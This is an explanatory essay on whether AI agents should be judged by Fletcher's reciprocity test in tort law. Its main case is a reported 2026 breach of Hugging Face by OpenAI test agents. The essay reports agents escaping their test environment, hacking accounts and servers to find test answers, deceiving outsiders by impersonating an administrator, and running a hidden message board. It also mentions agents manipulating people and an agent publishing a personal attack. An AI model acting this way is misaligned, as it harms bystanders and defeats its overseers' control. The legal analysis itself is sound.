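# Should AI Agents Be Judged by Whether the Risks They Impose on Bystanders Are Reciprocal?

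## AI agents, bystanders and the question of who bears the risk

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, on other people's systems or in the physical world, with little human direction at each step. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. An agent might repair a program, answer a company's mail or drive a car. Any of these tasks can go wrong and harm someone who had nothing to do with the agent. Either that person or the people behind the agent must then bear the loss.

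AI agents are usually developed and operated by companies. The developer trains the model, which is the learned program at the agent's core. The operator puts an agent built on that model to work. One firm may do both. A user gives the agent tasks or chooses to deal with it, as a passenger does by ordering a driverless taxi. A bystander is a person or organization that the agent's actions can affect but that neither runs the agent nor has agreed to deal with it.

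Agreement matters because it lets people settle terms. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of how people assign fault for harm involving AI, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer and a separate operator can decide by contract how to share the cost if the system malfunctions. A bystander has no contract with either of them and has to rely on tort law.

### Tort law and two tests for risk

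Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue whoever is responsible and recover money, even without a contract between them. Most tort liability in the United States rests on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach in fact caused the injury, that the two were connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant liable, and that damage resulted.

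Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful he was. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would extend this rule to advanced AI. Porcaro gives the example of dynamite blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected whatever the crew does to prevent it.

The agent cannot be the defendant under either rule. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can neither bear fault in law nor compensate anyone, and a claim has to be brought against a human being or a company. Judging an agent therefore means judging the people who built it and put it to work. Jurors may not find this natural. In the experiment, 199 American participants each divided the fault in two invented cases, and 36% of them put some of it on the AI system. When the researchers told participants that the system could bear none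 and had them divide the fault again, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the records that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. That range is very wide, and in at least one of the cases the victim had contributed to the loss by failing to check a scammer's claim, which a bystander has usually not done. But the shift is a reason to be clear from the start about whose conduct is being judged.

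Under the reciprocity test, which the legal theorist George Fletcher set out in 1972, victims may recover damages if they were harmed by a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any they imposed in return, unless the person who created that risk has an excuse. People who expose one another to much the same risks, as drivers on the same road do, each bear their own losses.

The expected-harm test belongs to a rival view of what tort law is for. Conduct passes the test if it minimizes the sum of expected harm and the cost of preventing it, taking the conduct's benefits into account. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all possible harms.

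Suppose that each run of an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing an outsider $50,000. The expected harm is $50 a run. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $25 a run, so the operator ought to install it if it costs $20 a run but may leave it out if it costs $30. The outsider's own conduct toward the operator affects this calculation only if it changes the numbers. Under the reciprocity test, the calculation is irrelevant, and what matters is whether the outsider was exposing the operator to a comparable risk.

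### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was both developer and operator. The agents were not in commercial use, and no customer had set the task.

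OpenAI reported a week later that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had entered four accounts on four other services. They used two of the accounts in the intrusion and only read the contents of the other two. According to Axios, in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed to reporters that the agents had hacked the assets of a Modal customer.

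Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but had not finished checking whether partners or customers had lost data. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. It said the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform. Some had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

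The known loss is mostly the work of responding to the breach. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. Neither company gave a cost for this work in these statements. Porcaro, writing at the end of July, called the reported data compromise "fairly benign" and added that it is easy to imagine more sensitive targets. Both tests concern risk, so anyone applying them to the breach has to consider the harm the agents were in a position to do, and a modest loss does not by itself show that the risk was modest.

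OpenAI took about a week after the intrusion ended to learn that it was responsible. The main intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were involved. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it had been affected. On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's own systems set off an investigation. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in the investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realized that the two incidents were the same. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters, in a story that iTnews reprinted as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. For several days, then,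 Hugging Face knew it had been harmed but didn't know whom to seek compensation from.

The breach was also the subject of the first brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts. In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel noted that no human directed the individual steps and that such failures can cross company and national borders. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it gave two interpretations of what went wrong. The obvious one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents aims nobody intended, and that such agents may break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done.

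Those readings point to different kinds of liability. If OpenAI skipped ordinary precautions, negligence law applies. If agents can do this despite every reasonable precaution, a victim who has to prove carelessness may recover nothing, and only strict liability would help. OpenAI's own account gives the first reading a good deal of support. The company had not monitored these tests the way it monitored much of its other work, and it judged that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, complained that the panel had treated the episode mainly as a defect in the model and had sidelined corporate liability. The evidence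 OpenAI has published supports their complaint, though previously unknown flaws in other companies' software also contributed to the episode.

When OpenAI reran the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround its model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions, so this case does not directly measure the risk of commercial agents. The result also shows how much of the risk the operator controlled.

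### A driverless taxi and an office agent

The breach is unusual because the harm was digital, the victims were mostly companies, and the agents were doing something that is a crime when a person does it on purpose. Two hypothetical cases that are more ordinary provide a contrast.

In one, a company runs driverless taxis on city streets, and a pedestrian is waiting to cross. The passenger, who ordered the ride and accepted its terms, is a user. The pedestrian is a bystander and could lose a leg or be killed, whereas Hugging Face lost data and working hours. A pedestrian who steps off the curb without looking can also injure the passenger by forcing a hard stop, but the taxi poses a far greater danger to the pedestrian. However, human drivers have exposed pedestrians to this danger for more than a century, and many of the people on the sidewalk drive cars themselves on other days.

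In the other case, a firm gives an agent access to its email and its code. The agent writes to suppliers and strangers, chases invoices and submits changes to software that outsiders maintain. Most of what it sends is harmless, but occasionally it sends a false statement to someone who relies on it, or faulty code that ends up in a stranger's product. Each loss is likely to be small, and the people affected may be scattered and unaware of one another. They also send email and code, some of it perhaps through agents, so it is far from obvious that the risk is one-sided.

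An incident from 2026 resembles this case, although it did not arise from office work. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving their tasks. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that from May 26 the agents made some of their edits under an administrator's name, and that they set up an account whose name differed from the administrator's by one nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the episode. Moody also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents invented human identities to manipulate people. So agents can deceive outsiders no one told them to contact, but neither episode shows how often an assistant in an ordinary office does so.

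### Paying, changing and stopping

People who argue over who should be held responsible for an agent often conflate three questions: whether someone must pay for the harm, whether the agent or the way its operator runs it must be changed, and whether the agent may run at all. All three came up within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI to pay it $100 million in computing power and to hand over the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

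A public interest law group, not Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in September. Beyond money, the group asked a California court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Such an order could let the agents keep running if OpenAI changed them or their surroundings enough. OpenAI had already made some changes on its own, including a requirement that its more capable models be monitored during training and tests that involve tool use.

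OpenAI deactivated the research prototype and paused its largest planned training run. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

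An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A blasting company must pay for every window it breaks, but it may keep blasting because people need tunnels. Nobody is owed compensation for an agent that has never hurt anyone, but the agent may still be too dangerous to run. The reciprocity test, as stated above, covers only when a victim may recover compensation. Using it to set conditions on how an agent runs requires a further argument, and using it to justify a ban requires a stronger one.

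## The reciprocity test as George Fletcher set it out

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) complained that tort scholars had largely stopped asking what one person owes another after an accident, and instead asked which rule would spread losses, deter accidents or keep their total cost down. He called this approach the paradigm of reasonableness. It includes the expected-harm test, under which the victim recovers nothing if the risk was worth taking.

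His alternative, the paradigm of reciprocity, has two steps. The court first decides whether the victim has a right to compensation, which depends on whether the risk that injured him was nonreciprocal. It then decides whether it is fair to make this defendant pay, which depends on whether the defendant has an excuse. At both steps the court considers only the two parties, not how useful the defendant's activity is to everyone else or how the judgment might affect other people's behavior.

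Fletcher meant this partly as a description of the law. He argued that courts had decided personal injury cases this way until the middle of the nineteenth century, and that many later decisions still made most sense on the same basis. In a short retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) thought this history was the article's real contribution. Other scholars mostly cited the article for its Kantian theory, which bases liability on the parties' rights rather than the general welfare.

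### Deciding whether the risk was nonreciprocal

Fletcher would compensate a victim injured by a risk "greater in degree and different in order from those created by ...", counting only the risks that the victim created for the defendant. He derived this test from cases in which courts had made people pay for harm caused by reasonable conduct.

In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s, Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water broke into an abandoned mine shaft and flooded the coal mine next door. (The mine's operator happens to share the theorist's name.) The builders had been careless, but the law did not hold Rylands responsible for that because they were independent contractors. Two higher courts held him liable anyway, and Fletcher thought neither had explained why. Judge Blackburn reasoned that water does mischief if it escapes. But the same is true of water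 in a household pipe or fire in a fireplace, and Fletcher doubted that Blackburn wanted strict liability for those. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of land, which Fletcher found closer to the truth. Rylands was using his land in a way out of keeping with the district, which exposed the miners to a danger they were not used to and would not have accepted as part of their way of life.

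*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) looks quite different. A captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship battered the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the shipping company pay for the damage.

The court's reason in each case does not explain the other. Building a reservoir does not involve using a neighbor's property, and tying up at a wharf is a normal thing to do with a ship. Fletcher saw in both cases that one party had exposed the other to a danger without facing a similar one in return. He tested the idea by changing the facts. If Rylands had built in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs, each owner could have flooded the others. If two sailors had tied their ships to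 the same buoy in rough weather, each ship could have scraped the other. In these versions, Fletcher would leave the loss with whoever suffered it. Strict liability would achieve little, because each owner would exchange the risk of an uncompensated flood for a similar risk of having to pay for someone else's.

Fletcher admitted in a footnote that *Vincent* does not fit the test perfectly. Ship owners and dock owners do business with each other and can settle in advance who pays for storm damage, so he treated the case as if this ship owner never had to bargain with a dock. That assumption fits bystanders, who have made no bargain with the people behind an agent. It also suggests that the test is less useful for an operator's own customers.

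With aircraft, the result of the test depends on who is hurt. A plane that crashes into a house harms someone who posed no danger to planes. In a 1966 draft, the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, proposed strict liability for damage on the ground. Two planes in the same airspace, however, endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, one side can recover from the other only by showing negligent flying or maintenance. Because the test compares two parties, neither a plane nor an AI agent is nonreciprocal in itself. The same agent could fail the test against a pedestrian and pass it against the operator of a similar agent.

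### Comparing with the community or with one activity

Fletcher argued that strict liability and negligence rest on the same comparison of risks, even though carelessness is irrelevant to the first and essential to the second. In his account, courts change only the background level of risk against which they make the comparison.

In strict liability cases, the background risk consists of the many small dangers that members of a community impose on one another. Most people have pets, children or friends who might injure a neighbor or damage his property, and these dangers roughly offset one another. Someone who keeps a wild animal or brings an unruly horse into the city creates more risk than this, as does someone who blasts rock or dusts crops, however carefully. If harm follows, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

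In negligence cases, the background risk is the danger that participants in a single activity impose on one another. An ordinary driver endangers other drivers about as much as they endanger him, so he owes them nothing for an accident. A driver who runs red lights imposes more danger than that, and on Fletcher's account the excess makes him negligent. If the victim was driving just as badly, the risks are equal and the victim recovers nothing. Fletcher was prepared to treat people who all drive negligently as a narrower community.

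Fletcher's driving example shows that he applied his definition loosely. A careless driver threatens the same sort of harm as a careful one, only with a higher probability. Taken literally, "different in order" would exclude this case, but Fletcher plainly meant to include it, so a large enough excess of risk seems to be sufficient. This matters for AI agents because many of them do what people already do. An agent that drives or writes email could fail the test just by being much more dangerous than the people around it who do the same thing.

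The reciprocity test also covers intentional attacks. Fletcher's example is a landlord who lunged at a woman and her husband with a pair of pliers. The attack sharply raised the danger to two particular people, and once a court has established this, the attacker's malice adds nothing to their claim for compensation. By the same reasoning, a court would not have to decide whether an AI agent that broke into a computer "meant" any harm.

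Fletcher acknowledged that risks can be hard to compare, and he had no formula for deciding when two activities, such as driving a car and riding a bicycle, create the same kind of risk. He was also unsure whether risks have to be simultaneous to offset each other. He left open, for example, the case of a motorist who hits a pedestrian walking to his own parked car, because the pedestrian would have imposed the same risk on others a few minutes later.

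### The right to equal security

Fletcher based the comparison on a principle of fairness, that everyone is entitled to as much security as is "compatible with a like security for everyone else". He modeled the wording on the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1958 had given each person an equal claim to the widest liberty "compatible with a like liberty for all". Fletcher offered this as an analogy and did not try to show that Rawls's arguments for equal liberty also support equal security. The principle therefore has to be judged on its own appeal and on how well it explains the cases.

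Fletcher described people who live together as waiving some of their security in exchange for the freedom to impose similar risks on one another. A driver, for example, gives up some security to pursue a more dangerous activity, so he cannot complain when another ordinary driver hits him. Someone exposed to more than this shared level of risk has lost security that other people still enjoy. If the extra risk injures him, damages compensate him for that lost security.

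Fletcher objected that the rival view lets most people gain at the expense of a few. Suppose a streetcar company knows its cars occasionally jump the tracks, and preventing this would require a substantial rise in fares. If the occasional accident costs less than prevention, the risk is acceptable under the expected-harm test, and the person hit by the streetcar gets nothing. Fletcher asked why the passengers should prosper at that person's expense. He compared the result to strict criminal liability, under which a court may convict a blameless person to deter others. The parallel is inexact, because a conviction condemns someone in a way that an unpaid medical bill does not, but Fletcher objected to both because one person must bear a heavy loss for everyone else's benefit.

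### Deciding whether the defendant has an excuse

A victim of a nonreciprocal risk may still go uncompensated, because Fletcher recognized compulsion and unavoidable ignorance as excuses. He found both in *Weaver v. Ward*, an English case of 1616. The judges there imagined a man whose hand someone else seized and used to strike a third person, and another whose musket shot hit someone who suddenly ran in front of it.

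Justifying a risk means saying that it was right to take it and that others may do the same. If a risk is excused, it is still considered excessive, but it seems unfair to single out this defendant, given how little choice or knowledge he had. The victim of an excused risk keeps his right to compensation but cannot enforce it against the defendant. Fletcher suggested that these victims might have priority in a public insurance scheme.

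His main example of compulsion is a New York cab driver who jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman on the running board. The abandoned cab endangered a crowd of pedestrians, but the court thought the driver's reaction excusable. A defendant who created the emergency himself cannot use this excuse. Developers and operators will rarely be able to use it either, because although competition may press them to release an agent early, they have far more choice than the driver had.

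Ignorance is more likely to matter. In *Smith v. Lampe* (1933), a driver honked his car horn in dense fog to warn off a tug that seemed to be heading for the shore of Lake Erie. The honking happened to match a signal that the captain was expecting to guide him into port, so he steered toward it, and a barge ran aground. The lower court ruled for the barge's owner, but the appeals court sided with the driver. Fletcher agreed that the honking was dangerous, but he thought nobody could fairly expect a driver to know every meaning a horn might have in fog.

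His other example is *Madsen v. East Jordan Irr. Co*. According to the opinion, an irrigation company was using explosives to repair its canal in May 1941, 100 yards from a mink farm. The farm's owner said the noise and vibration so frightened 108 mother mink that they killed 230 of their young. He argued that all mink are highly excitable when they have young with them. The Utah Supreme Court ruled for the company in 1942, reasoning that nobody would have anticipated this reaction. It treated this as a question of causation, holding in effect that the blast and the deaths were too loosely connected. Fletcher thought the court had really excused the company's ignorance.

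He also noticed that the driver did not know honking could do any harm, whereas the company knew blasting was dangerous and was ignorant only of this particular harm. Fletcher would have expected the company to lose if it had known about the mink. The decision did not bar every claim by mink farmers for noise. In *Summit View, Inc. v. W. W. Clyde & Co*, Chief Justice Henriod (1965) upheld damages for mink lost to the noise of heavy equipment.

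### Whether a developer can plead ignorance of what its agent did

Developers know that an agent may do something harmful that nobody asked for, but they usually do not know what it will do or whom it will hurt. Fletcher's examples support two different answers to the question of whether this kind of ignorance is an excuse.

The case against excusing a developer's ignorance of what its agent would do starts from *Smith*. The driver there had no reason to think he was endangering anyone, but a developer does. Fletcher observed that people in trades such as blasting and crop dusting seldom have an excuse, because they take up the work voluntarily and know its characteristic risks. A developer is in a similar position, since unpredictable behavior is a characteristic risk of agents. Ignorance also excuses only if it is unavoidable, and a developer can reduce its ignorance by testing and monitoring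 the agent. There is also something perverse about allowing this defense, since the developers of the least predictable agents would have the strongest claim to it.

*Madsen* supports the opposite answer. The irrigation company knew its explosives were dangerous but did not have to pay for a harm it could not have anticipated. Fletcher also cited cases about vicious dogs. Everyone knows that some dogs bite, but courts have refused to hold an owner liable when he had no reason to know that his own dog was dangerous. A developer could likewise know that agents sometimes misbehave and have no reason to expect what this one did. If a general awareness that anything might happen always defeated the plea, no developer could ever succeed with it, and the second step of the test would have no effect in cases about agents. Yet Fletcher insisted that both excuses apply even in strict liability cases.

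The point in time at which the defendant's knowledge is judged also matters. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man who was beating two fighting dogs apart raised his stick and hit someone behind him in the eye. Fletcher would ask whether the man could have been expected to know, as he raised the stick, that somebody was there. He thought courts went wrong when they asked whether it was sensible to separate the dogs at all, since that turns a question about excuses into a weighing of costs and benefits. A developer may not be watching when its agent does the damage, so the nearest equivalent to raising the stick is starting the agent with particular permissions and safeguards and leaving it running. The developer should be judged on what it could have learned by that time.

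Both answers seem right for some cases, depending on how narrowly one describes what the developer did not know. Developers nearly always know that agents can do some sort of harm but almost never know the exact steps an agent took, so excusing ignorance of those steps would excuse almost everything. The reasonable test is whether the developer knew the kind of harm and the kind of person likely to suffer it. If a company knows that its office agent sometimes sends false statements to suppliers, it cannot plead ignorance of one particular false statement. But suppose the agent sends a supplier an accurate and harmless message that happens to contain the code phrase the supplier's staff use to order a factory shutdown. The company should then have the excuse, as in the case of the horn in the fog.

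A California law signed in 2025 bars a related defense, that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's wording, under which defendants cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Fletcher's excuse is different because it concerns what the developer could have known, and a developer could make it while accepting full responsibility for its agent's actions.

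### Compensation without a right to stop the activity

A victim who succeeds at both steps wins money. Fletcher wrote that a breach of equal security does not by itself justify criminal penalties or an injunction, which is a court order to stop the activity. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others, such as those who live near a new airport. Fairness then requires compensating the people injured by the extra risk. Fletcher described this as "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

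Fletcher pointed to *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), in which New York's highest court dealt with pollution from a cement plant. The court treated the plant's liability for damages as a matter of the parties' rights. It considered the economic effect of closing the plant only when deciding whether to grant an injunction. Fletcher recognized that paying damages might itself force an activity to shut down. In that case, he would have the public subsidize the defendant or compensate the victims rather than leave the victims uncompensated.

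This protection from injunctions is for activities that do more good than harm. Fletcher remarked that if a court could have acted instantly in *Smith v. Lampe*, one would have wanted it to stop the honking, even though the driver had an excuse and owed nothing. A blaster, by contrast, may have to pay damages but be free to continue. In both examples, whether to stop the activity depends on whether the risk is worth taking, which the reciprocity test does not consider.

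### Applying the test to the Hugging Face breach

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that during OpenAI's hacking tests the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face exposed OpenAI to the kind of risk that any file host poses to people who download from it, such as a corrupted file. Neither company has suggested that Hugging Face was running anything likely to break into OpenAI. The risk OpenAI imposed was both greater than the one it faced and different in kind. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which makes it hard to treat as part of the ordinary background of risk.

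If Hugging Face had been running similar tests with equally weak containment, the two companies would have resembled the neighboring reservoir owners in Fletcher's variation, and Hugging Face would have needed to show that OpenAI had been unusually careless. Some AI developers may be in that position toward one another. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Either would have a weaker claim against OpenAI than Hugging Face has.

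Nobody compelled OpenAI to run the tests, so the only excuse left is ignorance. The agents' test environment had no direct internet access, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI could best plead ignorance by arguing, as the irrigation company might have, that it knew the work was dangerous but could not have anticipated this escape route.

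The earlier warnings weaken the plea considerably. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, an independent researcher found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and, as early as May 13, were using them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, although neither they nor OpenAI found any sign that it was part of the July breach. The independent researcher faulted OpenAI for failing to detect the probing at the time, so the episode is evidence of what OpenAI could have found out. An alert on June 27 is more damaging because staff saw it. Sabin reports that they traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, and decided the evaluation could continue.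 The main intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but stresses that it says this with the benefit of hindsight. That caution is fair, because Fletcher asks what one could have expected of the company at the time. But OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into computers, and its staff had already seen agents get around their restrictions. Even if it didn't know about the flaw in Artifactory, it had reason to expect that the agents might break into someone else's system. The excuse therefore fails, and under Fletcher's test OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation.

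California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product" (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Proof of that would defeat any plea of ignorance, but Hugging Face would not need it, because ignorance that OpenAI could have avoided is no excuse either. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out when other major AI firms had faced similar problems. That reply might help OpenAI against another developer with similar agents, but not against Hugging Face, which imposed no such risk on anyone.

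Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, arguing that its conduct resembles a public nuisance. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that sued in September, wants an injunction too. Lotz reports that the nonprofit relies on California's unfair competition law and its statutes on unauthorized access to data. On Fletcher's theory, a one-sided risk supports only a claim for damages, so both plaintiffs need these other grounds to get an injunction.

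## Deciding whose risks to compare

Fletcher's test compares the risks two parties impose on each other, but harm from an AI agent can involve a developer, an operator, a user and an outsider who tricks the agent into misbehaving. It may affect thousands of bystanders, some of whom run their own agents. Anyone applying the test has to choose which conduct to judge and whom to put on each side, and these choices can change the verdict.

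### An act, a kind of action or a whole deployment

In *Brown v. Kendall*, a man raised a stick to separate two fighting dogs, which was far more dangerous to the person behind him than separating dogs generally is. Fletcher objected that judging the general activity, rather than the raising of the stick, had the effect of "leveling the risk".

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose an office agent sends 10,000 messages a month. Of these, 100 tell one company about another's unpaid debts, and five of those 100 are false. Across all its messages, one in 2,000 is a damaging falsehood, which may be no worse than the rate for the firm's human staff. Among the messages about debts, the rate is one in 20. If a court looks only at one false message that has already lost somebody a contract, the harm seems to have been certain, and almost any harmful act judged this way would fail the test.

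It is best to judge each kind of action, rather than each single action or the whole deployment. A single message either does harm or does not, and it has a probability of doing harm only as one of a kind. Judging the whole deployment can hide a dangerous practice among thousands of harmless ones. The parties will still argue about how narrowly to define a kind, but a workable limit is what the operator could have told apart in advance. For example, if the operator could have required a person to approve messages about debts while letting the rest go out, messages about debts are a separate kind. Actions of the same kind that reach the same bystander should count together, since a million automated requests may knock a website offline even though each is harmless alone.

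### Who imposes the risk

Courts have given little guidance on who is legally responsible for an AI system. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025) that most current tort disputes over AI settle before a judge decides them. Scholars therefore argue largely by analogy.

Two older cases show that people can impose a risk without carrying out the harmful act themselves. Rylands had to pay for the flooded mine although independent contractors had built his reservoir. An operator is in a similar position when it deploys an agent for its own purposes and gives the agent access to the outside world. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, the California Supreme Court extended a car manufacturer's strict liability for defects to bystanders. The manufacturer was not driving, but George Fletcher focused on the risk its customers impose. Motorists as a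 group impose a one-sided risk on pedestrians, and they pay for it through the price of their cars if the manufacturer is liable. By the same reasoning, a developer can be held responsible for a risk that its customers' agents impose.

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers more detailed rules. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses it as a guide without claiming that it applies directly to AI. Whether people who delegate work are liable for the result depends heavily on how much they control the worker. Kolt warns that applying this rule naively to AI would reward operators for losing control of their agents. Two other rules are more useful. People who delegate work are liable for wrongs they authorized or later approved, and for harm caused by their own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the worker. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those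 who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The usual rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behavior is so hard to predict.

Kolt would divide liability among several contributors by considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm fits the reciprocity test fairly well because it helps show whose choices exposed the bystander to danger. The ability to pay does not fit, because Fletcher insisted that liability should depend on what defendants have done, not on who they are, and wanted to keep tort law distinct from taxation. The same objection applies in part to *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, in which Logue asks who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. On Fletcher's theory, a developer's wealth or insurance is no reason to hold it liable for a risk it did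 not impose.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, starts instead from the log of what the user and the agent did. A court would pick out the harmful step and ask four questions about it:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Did a traceable chain of steps lead from that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step that nobody had confirmed?

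If the user controlled every step, Yao treats the agent as a tool and applies ordinary product law. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A client generally is not liable for a contractor's methods, so liability for a harmful method tends to fall on the developer or the company that deployed the agent without adequate limits. If the agent replaced the user's goal with its own, the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

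One of Yao's cases closely resembles the office agent. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to submit code, respond to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao would judge the operator by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer might bear the main liability if its system allowed such posts without review.

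Kolt and Yao differ most over a user who sets a goal and stops paying attention. Yao would often release that user from liability, which comes close to rewarding inattention, the outcome Kolt warns against. But the bystander can still sue the developer or the operator, and Yao accepts that users who knowingly switch on an autonomous mode may share the fault. Yao's method also depends on records that the likely defendants keep. Yao would count missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them, which is essential for bystanders because they have no records of their own.

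Neither account depends on what risk the bystander imposed in return. *Brown*, *Rylands* and *Elmore* suggest that a court could take this into account by comparing the bystander separately with each company or person whose choices exposed him to the kind of action that harmed him. Anyone who imposed a one-sided risk on him and has no excuse should be liable to him, and the defendants can then divide the damages among themselves. Under a theory in *Just Strict Liability*, the comparison would be unnecessary, because delegating work that calls for human care to something incapable of care is itself a wrong, even when doing so is efficient and low in risk. The operator would then owe compensation even to a victim who had imposed an equal risk on it.

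### Anat Lior's network account

In *Artificial Intelligence Liability, Nonreciprocal Risks and Network Theory*, Lior (2019) proposes a way to identify both the one-sided risk and the person who should pay for it. The method combines Fletcher's test with network theory, which maps people or things as points (nodes) and the relationships between them as links (edges).

Lior set out the method in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*. After an accident, a court or regulator would map the victim, the AI system and the people connected to it, such as its programmer, owner and user, as a network. Each link represents a relationship, such as training, ownership or the harm itself, and may be weighted by its strength. The AI system will be central to this network, but Lior stresses that people direct it. She would hold liable the person or company with the most control,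 which she measures by the ability to monitor, guide and instruct the system.

Suppose an agent injures a stranger, and the network consists of the agent, its developer, its operator, a user and the stranger. Everyone is linked to the agent, and the operator also has contracts with the developer and the user. The simplest measure of centrality divides the number of links a node has by the number it could have, which here is four. The agent scores 4/4, the operator 3/4, the developer and the user 2/4 each, and the stranger 1/4. The agent comes first but cannot pay. The operator comes second only because it signed more contracts, which does not show who created the danger. To find the right defendant, the court has to examine the links for control. Lior's focus on capability helps here, because an operator that could have watched its agent remains responsible if it chose not to. OpenAI, for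 example, could have monitored its hacking tests as it monitored other work.

Lior (2021) also thinks networks make Fletcher's theory worth reconsidering. *The AI Accident Network* recounts that critics attacked the theory heavily when it appeared, and that the prominent account of strict liability became a rival one from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who would place the loss on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. One prominent criticism, for which Lior cites a 1972 article by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, was that judgments of nonreciprocity are subjective and depend on arbitrary analogies. Lior replies that the features of a network can help reveal which risks are one-sided, and that a networked society has created new ways for people to harm one another.

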